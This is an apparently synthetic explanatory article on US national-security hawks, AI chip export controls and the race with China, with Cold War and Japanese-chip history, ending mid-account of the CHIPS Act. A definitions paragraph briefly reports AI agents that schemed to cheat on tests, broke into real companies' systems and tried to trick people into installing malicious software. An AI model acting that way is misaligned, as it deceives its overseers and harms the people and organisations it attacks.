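# National-security hawks and the race with China in US AI policy

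## Who the national-security hawks are

In American debates about artificial intelligence (AI), national-security hawks are policymakers and analysts who judge AI policy first by its effect on US power relative to China. They include both Democrats and Republicans. Most want to keep the best computer chips out of China and protect American AI laboratories from theft. They have found allies on both aims among AI safety advocates, whose main concern is catastrophic harm from advanced AI, including loss of human control over it. But most hawks have opposed the domestic regulation and pauses in development that many safety advocates want.

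A Senate hearing on December 3, 2026 showed both the alliance and the quarrel. The Banking Committee had called Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for AI chips, to explain how its products had reached China despite US restrictions. Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the committee, opened with the race frame, the description of AI development as a contest that the United States or China will win. "There will be a winner in the race to control machine intelligence," he said, and he ruled out sitting the race out (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, the senior Democrat, spoke next. She called to "rein in unlimited development of artificial intelligence" and promised to fight for that in the next Congress (YubaNet, 2026,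 *Warren Opening Statement at Jensen Huang Hearing*). Immediately afterward she said that, whatever people thought of regulation, she had not met one American of either party who would let China's military use American AI against the United States. Republicans were no gentler with Huang than Warren was. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) describes Katie Britt of Alabama suggesting that his mistakes came from arrogance and Pete Ricketts of Nebraska calling for subpoenas of Nvidia's board.

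Scott wants to win the race with China and Warren wants to slow it, but both want to keep the same chips from China. Their agreement makes sense only if one knows what the chips do.

### The basic terms

Current AI models are very large sets of numbers. Developers train a model by repeatedly adjusting its numbers until the outputs are good, which takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. Ordinary processors are too slow for this, so developers fill data centers with specialized chips. People in the field call the processing power of these chips "compute." Developers need it to train a model and again each time someone uses the model.

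Hawks care about compute because they think China is weakest there. A witness from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, made this argument to the House Foreign Affairs Committee in January 2026. FDD's *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party* (2026) says leadership in AI depends on engineers, data, electricity, attractive applications and powerful computers, and that China is doing well at most of these. But China cannot make the best chips in quantity. American companies design them, and factories in Taiwan and South Korea make the chips and their advanced components. The witness cited an estimate by Chris McGuire, a former US official, that the best American AI chips were about five times as powerful as those of Huawei, China's leading designer, and, based on Huawei's own product plans, would be seventeen times as powerful by 2027.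 The witness was arguing against chip sales, but Chinese developers were also complaining of a chip shortage. Yao Shunyu, chief scientist at the Chinese technology company Tencent, had just told a conference in China that production capacity was the main bottleneck.

Chips are also heavy, countable objects that somebody has to ship, which makes them a natural target for an export control, a rule that forbids the sale of listed goods, software or know-how to foreign buyers or requires a license for it. In his opening statement, Scott listed the ways around such a rule: smuggling, intermediaries in third countries, and remote access, in which a Chinese developer uses American chips in a data center in Singapore, Malaysia or Thailand without the chips entering China.

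A model's weights are the numbers that training produces. They are stored in a file, and anyone who copies it has the model without having paid to train it. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, and have no practical way to recall the copies. A rival who cannot get the weights can still try distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another.

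Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at nearly all mental work, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026) gives some current examples: AI agents that schemed to cheat on tests, broke into real companies' systems and tried to trick people into installing malicious software. A pause is a national or international halt to developing more capable models.

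### The test that defines the camp

The FDD witness began by asking the committee to imagine a debate over selling China the propulsion systems that keep American nuclear submarines quiet, or a prototype of the next US fighter jet, and said members would laugh at the idea. Yet the government had just agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, an advanced AI chip. The witness expected the sales to strengthen Chinese nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, drones and surveillance, and to help subsidized Chinese companies take business from American ones. Throughout, the witness judged policies by whether they widened or narrowed the American lead, and did not discuss whether the most advanced systems would be safe in American hands.

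The argument relies heavily on the submarine comparison, maybe too heavily. A submarine drive has one kind of customer and one use, but a chip that can train a model for weapons research can also run an office assistant, and sales of it help pay for the next American chip. John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, acknowledged both sides in the committee's *Moolenaar Statement on Jensen Huang's Resignation from NVIDIA* (2026). He wrote that the national interest requires Nvidia and other American "AI champions" to succeed, but never by giving Chinese companies their most advanced chips.

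Hawks who agree on the test can therefore still disagree on policy. In 2024, Biden administration officials disagreed over a $1.5 billion deal between Microsoft and G42, a data-center company in the United Arab Emirates. According to CNAS's *A Fight Among China Hawks Could Imperil U.S. AI Dominance* (2024), Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo led a faction that wanted to share American AI technology with partner countries so that China could not dominate those markets, while her department was reportedly considering limits on chip exports to the Emirates. Both positions are considered hawkish, as are both sides of a later, more prominent dispute over whether to deny China advanced chips or sell it enough to keep it dependent on American technology.

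Outsiders have found the test vague about what the danger is. Jessica Kuntz, a technology-policy consultant, observed in *Who's Afraid of the PRC?* (2024) that American policymakers almost universally treated losing to China as worse than any other risk from AI, and that they rarely spelled out what they feared from a China equipped with it. Kuntz named surveillance, military uses and cyberattacks as the usual answers. The FDD testimony is more specific, listing nearly a dozen military fields, but it gives little idea of how far a given number of chips would shift the balance in any of them.

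### Committees, agencies and think tanks

The camp's best-known base in Congress grew out of a failed attempt at bipartisanship. On May 7, 2020, Kevin McCarthy, then the House Republican leader, announced a China Task Force of 15 members, all Republicans. Democrats had agreed to take part but withdrew in February without a public explanation; Axios' *House Republicans announce new China task force without Democrats* (2020) relays an account that they had disagreed over who would serve. Michael McCaul of Texas chaired the group, whose members came from 14 committees, according to the Office of Rep. Guy Reschenthaler's *Reschenthaler Selected for China Task Force to Counter Current and Future Threats* (2020). One member, Jim Banks of Indiana, used an adjective that safety advocates apply to AI when he called China "the greatest existential threat the United States faces today," in remarks archived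 by Vote Smart, which collects politicians' statements.

AI was a minor topic for the task force. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul, Leader McCarthy, China Task Force Members Roll Out 2020 Report* says members met more than 130 leaders and made over 400 recommendations, but Kuntz notes that the technology chapter dealt mainly with Chinese equipment for 5G mobile networks. The chapter listed AI among the "technologies of tomorrow," along with quantum computing and self-driving vehicles.

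After winning the House in 2022, Republicans tried again, this time with Democrats. On January 10, 2023, the House voted 365 to 65 to create a committee on American competition with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), known as the House Select Committee on the CCP. All 65 opponents were Democrats, but 146 Democrats voted in favor, according to The Hill's *House easily passes resolution to create bipartisan China select committee*. CAPAC (2023), the caucus of Asian Pacific American members of Congress, stayed neutral. Its chair, Judy Chu, called concerns about Beijing's actions legitimate but had reservations about the committee. The first chairman was Mike Gallagher, a Wisconsin Republican who later went to work for the defense software company Palantir. The founding resolution allowed for 16 members, but by February the committee had 13 Republicans and 11 Democrats, according to *What To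 Expect From The House Select Committee On China* (Reade, Skillman and Marotta, 2023).

The House China committee has little formal power. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *H. Res. 11* (2023), it may investigate, hold hearings and recommend policy, but it may not act on any bill. Its influence depends on publicity and on persuading the committees that write law. The resolution set a deadline of December 31, 2024 for its reports, and the House then renewed the committee for the next Congress (McMullan, 2025, *The China Committee is Back in the 119th Congress*).

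Several of those committees matter for AI. House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking handle export-control law. The two Armed Services committees draft the annual defense bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). Congress often attaches other measures to it because it nearly always passes. The Intelligence committees oversee the spy agencies and see their classified assessments of China. Members of these committees often act together. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Statement on Jensen Huang's Reinstatement at NVIDIA* (2026), issued in November, the Republican chairmen Moolenaar (Select Committee), Brian Mast (Foreign Affairs) and Rick Crawford (House Intelligence) promised answers on the "mass smuggling" of Nvidia products.

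In the executive branch, the central office is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces export controls at the Commerce Department. The Pentagon also reviews license applications and is a large buyer of military AI. BIS has hawks on its staff but doesn't reliably side with them. The FDD witness credited some Commerce officials with trying to attach conditions to the H200 sales, which the witness wanted stopped. When the three House chairmen asked Huang to appear before Congress, they also sent a letter to Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Mast, and Crawford Send Second Request to Jensen Huang* (2026).

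Outside government, four Washington think tanks appear repeatedly in this debate: the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) and the Hudson Institute. Their analysts testify, draft proposals and move in and out of government jobs.

Not everyone who holds one of these seats is a hawk. Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, long the top Democrat on the Select Committee, co-sponsored a bill that would have blocked the H200 sales. His successor in 2026, Ro Khanna of California, told reporters after his first hearing that he was open to selling China chips of that older generation, though Stephen Nellis of Reuters reported that he stopped short of endorsing President Trump's decision. The clearest Republican hawk in the Senate is Tom Cotton of Arkansas, who chairs the Intelligence Committee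 and sponsored the Chip Security Act. In *Republicans Break With Trump Over Jensen Huang* (Jimison, 2026), he recalls warning the administration "from the start" about smuggling and remote access. His Democratic counterpart on the committee, Mark Warner of Virginia, takes a different approach, arguing that the country can tighten AI safety and stay ahead of China (*Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety without losing race*, PBS News, 2026).

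### Neighbors and overlaps

Hawks worry about who will hold the most powerful AI, while safety advocates doubt that whoever holds it will be able to control it. Safety advocates would therefore fear a misaligned superintelligence even if it were built in the United States.

Chip sellers, fast-building AI companies and the officials who side with them are harder to tell from hawks, because they also talk about a race. Huang said in November 2025 that China was going to win it, then revised this to say China was "nanoseconds behind." Others in Washington concluded that the controls were pointless and the United States might as well sell. Sam Altman, head of the AI company OpenAI, wrote in 2024 of a contest between democratic and authoritarian AI. The difference in practice is that hawks will give up an American company's revenue to hold China back. Some people fall in between. Michael Kratsios,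 an industry executive in 2024 and later Trump's science adviser, wanted export restrictions together with a government push to sell American AI abroad.

Other lawmakers object to technology companies at home, and Warren began as one of them. When Congress considered blocking state AI laws through the NDAA, Markey and Warren, both Democratic senators from Massachusetts, called the idea "a massive giveaway to Big Tech." Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar of Texas aimed their bill to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI at "AI oligarchs," according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office.

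One person can belong to two of these groups. Warren backed a pause on advanced AI in September 2026. The day before, Steve Bannon, a White House strategist in Trump's first term, had called for executive action to slow AI down and for cutting China off from American chips. *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026) reports both positions. Warren was already concerned about chips before the scandal around Huang. In June, at a hearing on AI and the economy, she spoke of AI's growing risks and of "millions more American chips" going to China in a single sentence (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). *The Nvidia scandal is Elizabeth Warren's moment* (Curi, 2026) describes Republican China hawks as her allies on three chip bills. "Ally" is probably the right word, because she arrives at their policy from a long campaign against corporate power.

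### Four issues

Between hawks and safety advocates, the main points of contact are these:

- Chip controls: most of both camps favor them, hawks to keep China behind and safety advocates to limit who can build dangerous systems.
- Lab security: both want model weights protected from theft, and hawks have added distillation to the list of threats.
- Domestic regulation: most safety advocates want binding rules for AI developers, and most hawks have resisted rules that might slow American companies.
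- Pauses: many safety advocates want one, and most hawks refuse, on the ground that China would keep going.

The dividing line follows from the hawks' test. Chip controls and lab security mainly burden China. Nvidia loses sales, but American AI developers may gain. Warren and Banks, by then a senator, promoted their GAIN AI Act partly on that basis. In the Senate Banking Committee's *Statement by Senator Elizabeth Warren on Senate Passage*, she promised that American customers would no longer "wait in line behind China's tech giants" for chips. Likewise, the Select Committee's April 2026 report on Chinese methods of acquiring AI accused China of both smuggling chips and fraudulently extracting American models' capabilities, according to Pearson (2026), in *China Gets Restricted AI Chips Via Smuggling, House Panel Says*. Regulation and pauses, by contrast, fall first on American laboratories.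 A hawk can accept them only if persuaded that they would reduce the American lead only slightly, as Warner is about safety rules, or that China would be bound as well.

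## 1957–1993: Sputnik, the missile gap and Japanese chips

American officials judged technology policy by a rival's progress long before the rival was China, and people in the AI debate still refer to those earlier contests. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 invokes the space race, and the investor Marc Andreessen called a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek "AI's Sputnik moment." Such comparisons draw on three scares: the Soviet satellite of 1957, the "missile gap" that followed it, and Japan's advance in computer chips in the 1980s. Each began with a real foreign success, after which Americans usually overestimated what the rival would do next.

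### Sputnik

On August 26, 1957, the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM). On October 4, a rocket of the same type put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit. A rocket that could reach orbit could also deliver a nuclear bomb to an American city, and nobody had a defense against it. Many Americans also concluded that Soviet schools were better than theirs.

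In April 1957, President Eisenhower's National Security Council ordered studies of bomb shelters. More than ninety people worked on the one led by H. Rowan Gaither Jr., according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. His expert panel's report, *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age* (1957), reached the council on November 7. It estimated that the Soviet economy was more than a third the size of the American one and growing 50 percent faster. The panel assumed that the Soviet threat would become critical by 1960, according to the Army War College's War Room. It recommended about $44 billion of extra spending over five years, roughly a year's defense budget, with more than half going to shelters. Eisenhower rejected most of this, but the secret report leaked to the *Washington Post* in December.

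The fear about schools rested on the claim that the Soviet Union was training two to three times as many scientists and engineers as the United States. Journalists and officials took this ratio from tables of Soviet graduates compiled by Nicholas DeWitt, a Russian émigré at Harvard. DeWitt had warned against reading them that way, partly because many of the Soviet students took their courses by mail. The historian David Kaiser (2012), in *Booms, Busts, and the World of Ideas*, explains that the ratio held only if one combined engineering with agriculture and health and left out science and mathematics. When science and mathematics are included and agriculture and health are left out, the Soviet advantage shrinks by a factor of ten. In physics the United States led two to one. All of this was in print before Sputnik flew, but the physicist Hans Bethe was still repeating the ratio on the radio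 in 1958 without knowing where it came from.

The US government responded quickly to Sputnik. In February 1958 the Pentagon set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which a decade later paid for the forerunner of the internet. In July Congress created the space agency NASA, and in September it passed the National Defense Education Act.

The education act owed its passage to a Senate clerk, Stewart McClure, who had watched the Senate repeatedly pass school-aid bills only for the House to kill them. In an interview for the Senate Historical Office's *The National Defense Education Act* (1983), McClure recalled telling his chairman, Lister Hill of Alabama, that Sputnik was their opportunity. McClure also invented the act's name. "It was a horrible title, but it worked," he said, because nobody could attack it. If opponents called the bill socialism, its sponsors could answer with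 testimony from Edward Teller, the hydrogen-bomb physicist.

The rocket behind the alarm turned out to be a poor weapon. Crews could not keep it fueled for long, and it needed so much ground equipment that the Soviets deployed it at only one operational location, as Bird and Bird explain in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a collection of CIA documents and essays.

The education act is harder to judge. It released about $1 billion and paid for 7,000 graduate fellowships in four years. A Senate account copied in Time.Graphics' *National Defense Education Act* ranks it among the most successful laws on higher education, and college enrollment rose from 3.6 million to 7.5 million in the 1960s. But the baby boom reached the colleges in 1964 and would have filled many of those seats anyway. Kaiser compares the growth of physics to a speculative bubble. When defense money shrank, annual physics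 doctorates fell by 47 percent between 1971 and 1980, and at one point 1,053 physicists were competing for 53 advertised jobs. He doesn't regret the money for universities, only how carelessly everyone arrived at it.

### The missile gap

The missile gap began as a bomber gap. At a Moscow air show in July 1955, American attachés counted 28 new Bison bombers. Air Force analysts assumed that twice as many existed, and forecasts soon rose to 500 by the early 1960s. The historian Timothy Naftali, speaking at the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, said the Soviets had flown the same planes past repeatedly. Fred Kaplan, a journalist on the same panel, is more cautious in a book chapter that Bird and Bird reprint, where he writes that analysts came to suspect the trick but never confirmed it. The forecast fell instead because CIA economists noticed that the bombers'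 tail numbers ran from 20 to 24 or 30 to 34 but never from 25 to 29, which meant the factory was building planes in batches of five rather than the ten the Air Force had assumed.

Because of Sputnik, the analysts did not have to ask whether they had also misjudged Soviet aims. In November 1957, the intelligence agencies jointly forecast that the Soviets would have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962. According to Kaplan, Air Force Intelligence had simply reused the old bomber number for missiles.

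Some of the people who spread the alarm had money at stake. By August 1958 the CIA had detected only six Soviet ICBM tests. Thomas Lanphier worked for Convair, which made the American Atlas missile, and he told Senator Stuart Symington, a Missouri Democrat with presidential ambitions, that the agency was missing many more. The two men took this to the CIA's director, whose staff investigated and found nothing to support the claim. Lanphier was right that six tests could not lead to hundreds of missiles within a year or two, since Convair needed about twenty to make a missile ready. But he concluded that the CIA had missed tests, when the mistake was in the forecast of hundreds of missiles.

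The agencies tried again in February 1960. A CIA history in the same collection sets their forecasts of Soviet ICBM launchers beside the numbers that analysts later established:

| Date | Actual launchers | Joint forecast | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The highest figures came from the Air Force, which wanted money for its own missiles, and the lowest from the Army and Navy, which were competing with it for that money. In a further estimate that August, the Air Force predicted 700 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1963, the CIA's director 400, and the Army and Navy 200, which was still more than double the actual number.

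John F. Kennedy, then a senator running for president, used the gap against Eisenhower's party. "We are facing a gap on which we are gambling with our survival," he told the Senate, in a speech quoted in Time's *The Missile Gap Flap*. Day notes in *Of myths and missiles* that Kennedy had a briefing in July 1960 that covered Soviet missiles, although his defenders have said he lacked the secret intelligence. The briefing probably didn't settle the matter, because official forecasts still predicted hundreds of Soviet missiles. Greg Thielmann, a former Senate intelligence staffer, writes in the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* that people mistakenly compared the missiles the Soviets could build with those the United States planned to build. The Soviet Union never had more ICBMs in place than the United States during the supposed gap.

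Satellites ended the argument over the missile gap. Sputnik had crossed every border without a protest, which made it easier for the United States to fly its own satellites over other countries. In August 1960 a secret American satellite called Corona returned more usable film of the Soviet Union than all 24 flights of the U-2 spy plane. To rule out a gap, analysts still needed photographs of nearly every place where missiles might be. They also had help from Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who told the CIA in 1961 that the gap was a hoax.

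In *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (September 21, 1961), the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. They now believed the Soviets had built only a few of the clumsy first model and were waiting for a better one. The agencies forecast 75 to 125 launchers by mid-1963, which proved right. The Air Force dissented and predicted about 250.

By then Kennedy was president, and the gap had become an embarrassment. When reporters learned in February 1961 that his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, saw no gap, the White House denied the story. In October Kennedy had McNamara's deputy announce American superiority in a speech that Kennedy edited line by line, according to Reeves's *Missile Gaps and Other Broken Promises*. On a later White House tape that the JFK Library played at its panel, McNamara calls the gap a myth and Kennedy jokes that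 he was one of those who spread it. The United States still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman ICBMs.

Soviet records opened since then support the low estimates. Naftali said they show that Soviet leaders feared an American attack and in late 1959 were moving money toward consumer goods, while Nikita Khrushchev boasted about missiles to hide Soviet weakness. Naftali also defended the people who were fooled, asking how a president without good intelligence could safely tell the public that the Soviets were bluffing when they were threatening Berlin and acting as if they were ahead.

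### Japanese chips

Japan was an ally, and its lead in memory chips was real. By 1986 American companies had 5 percent of the market for DRAM, the standard type of computer memory, according to the Cato Institute. Between 1975 and 1985 Japan's share of all chips sold on the open market doubled to 40 percent, while the American share fell from 60 percent to below 50. American chipmakers accused Japan of closing its home market and of "dumping," or selling abroad at unfairly low prices. Quality also mattered. Hewlett-Packard had found in 1980 that Japanese memory chips failed far less often than American ones. The Pentagon worried that its weapons would come to depend on foreign parts.

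Under the Semiconductor Agreement of 1986, Japan promised to stop dumping chips in the United States and elsewhere. It also agreed to help foreign companies win 20 percent of the Japanese chip market within five years. Irwin (1996), in *The U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Trade Conflict*, calls the agreement one of the decade's most controversial trade measures. In March 1987 President Reagan decided that Japan was violating it and announced 100 percent tariffs on $300 million of Japanese goods. Irwin's longer history, *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry* (1996), calls this the first such retaliation against Japan since the Second World War.

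Two scandals in those months brought national security into the trade fight. In one, Fujitsu, a Japanese electronics company, offered to buy most of Fairchild, a pioneer of the American chip industry. Reagan's defense and commerce secretaries objected, even though Fairchild already belonged to Schlumberger, a French-controlled company. Fujitsu withdrew in March 1987. Congress responded the next year with the Exon-Florio amendment, which lets the president block foreign takeovers on security grounds.

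In the other scandal, a Toshiba subsidiary sold the Soviet Union machine tools for shaping quieter submarine propellers, and Kongsberg, a Norwegian arms maker, supplied the computer controls. Both sales broke the rules of CoCom, the body through which Western allies agreed on what to keep from communist countries. Members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol, and the 1988 trade act barred the Toshiba and Kongsberg units involved from the American market for three years. It is uncertain how much damage the sales did, because Soviet submarines had started to become quieter before the machines arrived.

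In February 1987 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, called for a joint effort with industry to improve chip manufacturing. Fourteen American companies formed Sematech, a research consortium in Austin, Texas. Congress gave it $100 million a year through the Pentagon, and the companies matched that amount. Supporters of the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 looked back to Sematech as their model.

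American companies regained the lead in world chip sales in 1993, and people have argued ever since about who deserves the credit. The case for crediting the trade agreement is weak. Irwin recounts that it raised some chip prices so steeply that American computer makers, which bought the chips, got its antidumping terms removed in 1991. The economist Richard Baldwin argues in *The impact of the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement* (1994) that the agreement's price floor harmed American industry more than Japanese industry. The floor protected profits on memory chips, about 90 percent of which were made by Japanese companies. It did not apply inside Japan, so Japanese computer makers paid less for chips than their foreign rivals.

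South Korea gained the most in memory. Its share of the DRAM market rose from 5 percent in 1987 to 40 percent in 2001, while Japan's fell from 75 to 20, according to *1986 U.S.–Japan Semiconductor Agreement*, on Kris Yotam's wiki. Sematech has a better claim than the agreement to credit for the American industry's recovery, since it helped American toolmakers and chipmakers work to common standards. Irwin and another economist, Peter Klenow, found in 1996 that Sematech's members had reduced their total research spending, which suggests they were no longer duplicating one another's work. But Intel's move from memory to processors, and the personal computers that used them, probably mattered more than either policy.

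### An earlier AI race

Japan also set off a race in AI. In 1982 its trade ministry began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year attempt to build computers that could reason, translate and understand speech. The engineers planned to use formal logic, running on new machines that made many deductions at once. Edward Feigenbaum, an American AI researcher, and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned in their 1983 book *The Fifth Generation* that Japan could take over the computer industry. Rival programs followed in the United States, Britain and the European Community, as *Project START* recounts. An American assessment from those years, published by the Nautilus Institute (2012), noted "almost unanimous agreement" that security required American technical dominance. It added that the Japanese "may have done a great service" by waking everyone up.

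The Pentagon responded through ARPA, by then called DARPA. The agency presented its plan, *Strategic Computing* (1983), as a way to solve critical problems in defense. Robert Kahn, who had developed the idea, thought it foolish to promise particular uses for research with unpredictable results. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, thought Washington would not fund the research without such promises, according to the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*. Cooper prevailed. The program became a ten-year, billion-dollar effort in which DARPA promised the Army a robotic vehicle, the Air Force an electronic assistant for pilots, and the Navy software for managing battles, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer technology*.

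Neither country won the race. Japan's Fifth Generation project wound down in 1992 without a commercial product, after ordinary computers had improved faster than its specialized ones. It trained hundreds, perhaps thousands, of engineers, according to a *New York Times* report quoted by San José State University. DARPA moved money from AI toward fast general-purpose computers, and Strategic Computing faded out by 1993. Roland and Shiman conclude in the standard history, *Strategic Computing* (2002), that the program advanced many components but never produced machine intelligence.

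Both governments had mainly funded software that followed explicit rules. Today's AI grew out of neural networks, which learn from examples and were a small part of both plans. DARPA's vehicle research did produce one early success with them in 1989, when a neural network at Carnegie Mellon University learned to steer a van.

### How far the comparison goes

Intelligence about the rival is still uncertain. Nobody outside China knows exactly how many AI chips Huawei can make or how many American ones smugglers deliver. McGuire's forecast of Huawei's growing lag relies on the company's own plans, and Khrushchev showed that a rival's claims can mislead. But the missile-gap alarmists thought the United States was behind, while today's hawks say it is ahead in chips and want to keep it there. If they are overrating China as analysts once overrated the Soviets, the American lead is larger than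 they think. Some evidence is also easy to get now, since anyone can download and test a Chinese open-weight model, although that reveals little about the models that Chinese laboratories don't release.

Convair, the Air Force, the physicists and the chipmakers all gained from fear of a foreign rival, and an AI company that wants lighter regulation can gain from it now. But these interests no longer all favor the same policy, since talk of China's strength can also help Nvidia argue for selling it chips. Lanphier's case is a reason to check people's arguments as well as their motives, because he had an obvious stake and his arithmetic still exposed a contradiction that the CIA had not resolved.

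The race with China differs from these earlier contests mainly in the technology and the rival. Governments ordered and owned the missiles, whereas private companies build the leading AI models and sell access to them around the world. Developers can learn a good deal about a model by querying it and training another model on its answers, a method called distillation that had no equivalent for missiles. China is also a much larger competitor than the Soviet Union was. The Soviet economy that alarmed the Gaither panel was a little over a third the size of America's, while China's is about two-thirds as large at market exchange rates and larger than America's after adjusting for prices. Japan was nearly as rich as the United States, but it relied on Washington for defense and could be pressed into a trade agreement, whereas China has no such dependence.

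*Are You Really in a Race?* (2022), by Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher on catastrophic risk, describes how people acted when they wrongly believed they were in a race. Scientists who feared a German atomic bomb helped build an American one, though Germany had dropped any large-scale effort in 1942. Daniel Ellsberg, then a nuclear-war analyst, worked urgently to counter a Soviet missile force that barely existed. Belfield advises people in AI to make sure the other side is racing before they accept great risks to beat it.

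A race that does not exist when politicians announce it can still become real ten years later. Penkovsky told the CIA that the Soviets would eventually have many missiles, and around 1970 they passed the United States in number of ICBMs. American deployments in the meantime may have contributed to the Soviet buildup.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, doubts that being first is the right goal. In the usual account of how technology changes the balance of power, a country pulls ahead by inventing first and dominating a few new industries. Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that the important technologies are those many industries can use, such as electricity or computers, and that the country that spreads them most widely wins. Spreading them takes decades and depends more on large numbers of competent engineers than on a few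 brilliant inventors. Japan, one of his main cases, led in memory chips and consumer electronics, but American businesses adopted computers more widely, and American universities trained more people to work with them. By this account, the National Defense Education Act was a better response to a rival than the Minuteman missiles.

Ding draws on few cases, and they involve technologies that spread slowly. If an AI system could quickly give its owner a decisive advantage in cyberattacks, or speed up the research that produces its successor, a lead of a few months might matter in a way it never did for electricity. His theory also doesn't settle the dispute over chip controls, because a chip shortage would also slow AI's spread through China's economy.

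## 2016–2022: AI as a contest with China and the CHIPS and Science Act

In November 2016 Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, chaired the first congressional hearing devoted to AI. Most of his opening statement was about medicine, self-driving cars and economic growth. Near the end he cited a newspaper report that Chinese internet companies wanted to compete head-to-head with American ones in AI. He called the United States the leader in the field but warned that "ceding leadership" to China, Russia or others could harm national security, according to his office's *Sen. Cruz Chairs First Congressional Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*. Roll Call's *Winning the AI ‘arms race’ holds appeal for both parties* treats this as an early example of describing AI as a race. Cruz's version was mild, since he proposed nothing to hold China back and mainly wanted his colleagues to learn about AI.

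In May 2017 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the best Chinese player of Go, a board game that began in China. The investor Kai-Fu Lee later called AlphaGo's victories China's "Sputnik moment." That July the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to catch up with the leading countries in AI by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. These were only targets, and Japan's trade ministry had missed similar ones with its Fifth Generation project, but American hawks could now quote them from an official Chinese document.

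The hawks' first big technology fight with China was over Huawei's mobile networks. American officials feared that Beijing could use the company's 5G equipment to spy on other countries or shut down their networks. In May 2019 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to require licenses for American sales to Huawei. Huawei kept ordering the chips it designed from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that makes most of the world's advanced chips. So in 2020 BIS extended its controls to chips that foreign factories make for Huawei with American tools or software, and TSMC stopped supplying Huawei that September. The extended controls covered chips that never entered the United States, and BIS used the same method in its October 2022 controls on AI chips.

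### The AI commission

The defense act of August 2018 barred federal agencies from buying Huawei equipment and gave the Commerce Department permanent authority over export controls. It also created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a 15-member body chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Its members included three of Cruz's five witnesses from 2016 (Steve Chien of NASA, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Andrew Moore, by then at Google) and executives from Amazon and Oracle. Several commissioners therefore worked for companies that could profit from the spending the commission recommended.

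The commission's final report, published on March 1, 2021, ran to 752 pages, according to Federal Budget IQ's *AI Commission Makes Bold Funding Recommendations* (2021). The commissioners wrote that the United States "must win the AI competition that is intensifying strategic competition with China" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2021).

They wanted the country to stay at least two generations ahead of China in chip manufacturing and proposed a 40 percent tax credit for building plants. They also wanted the Netherlands and Japan to join the United States in refusing China the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon.

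On talent, they proposed an academy to train technologists for government and a "digital corps" modeled on the Army Medical Corps, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2021). They also wanted more visas for foreign scientists and a second National Defense Education Act.

The commissioners wanted the armed forces ready to fight with AI by 2025. They also wanted intelligence agencies to fully automate many tasks by 2030, according to VentureBeat. They opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons, partly because nobody could verify that Russia and China were complying, but they wanted all three countries to promise that only humans would decide to use nuclear weapons. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's *Draft Final Report* (2021) has a chapter on "justified confidence" in AI systems, meaning good reason to expect that they will work as intended. The commissioners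 cared about reliability mostly because commanders would not use systems they could not trust, and they did not see it as a reason to slow down.

### How the chips bill passed

Congress was already working on chips. In 2019 Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, and Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, talked in the Senate gym about a large research program to answer China's growing technological strength. Schumer soon proposed giving the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, $100 billion over five years for technologies such as AI (Thomas 2022, *Long-Awaited ‘CHIPS and Science Act’ Headed to Biden Following Congressional Drama*). The two senators introduced the proposal as the Endless Frontier Act in May 2020. A month later John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, and Mark Warner introduced a separate bill to subsidize chip factories. Congress included a version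 of that bill in the year's defense act but didn't fund it.

Then the pandemic disrupted chip supplies, and carmakers had to stop assembly lines. Schumer, who became majority leader in January 2021, combined chip money, research and other China measures into the U.S. Innovation and Competition Act. The Senate passed it that June. In February 2022 the House added many unrelated Democratic proposals and passed its own version with a single Republican vote. Negotiators spent months trying to reconcile the two.

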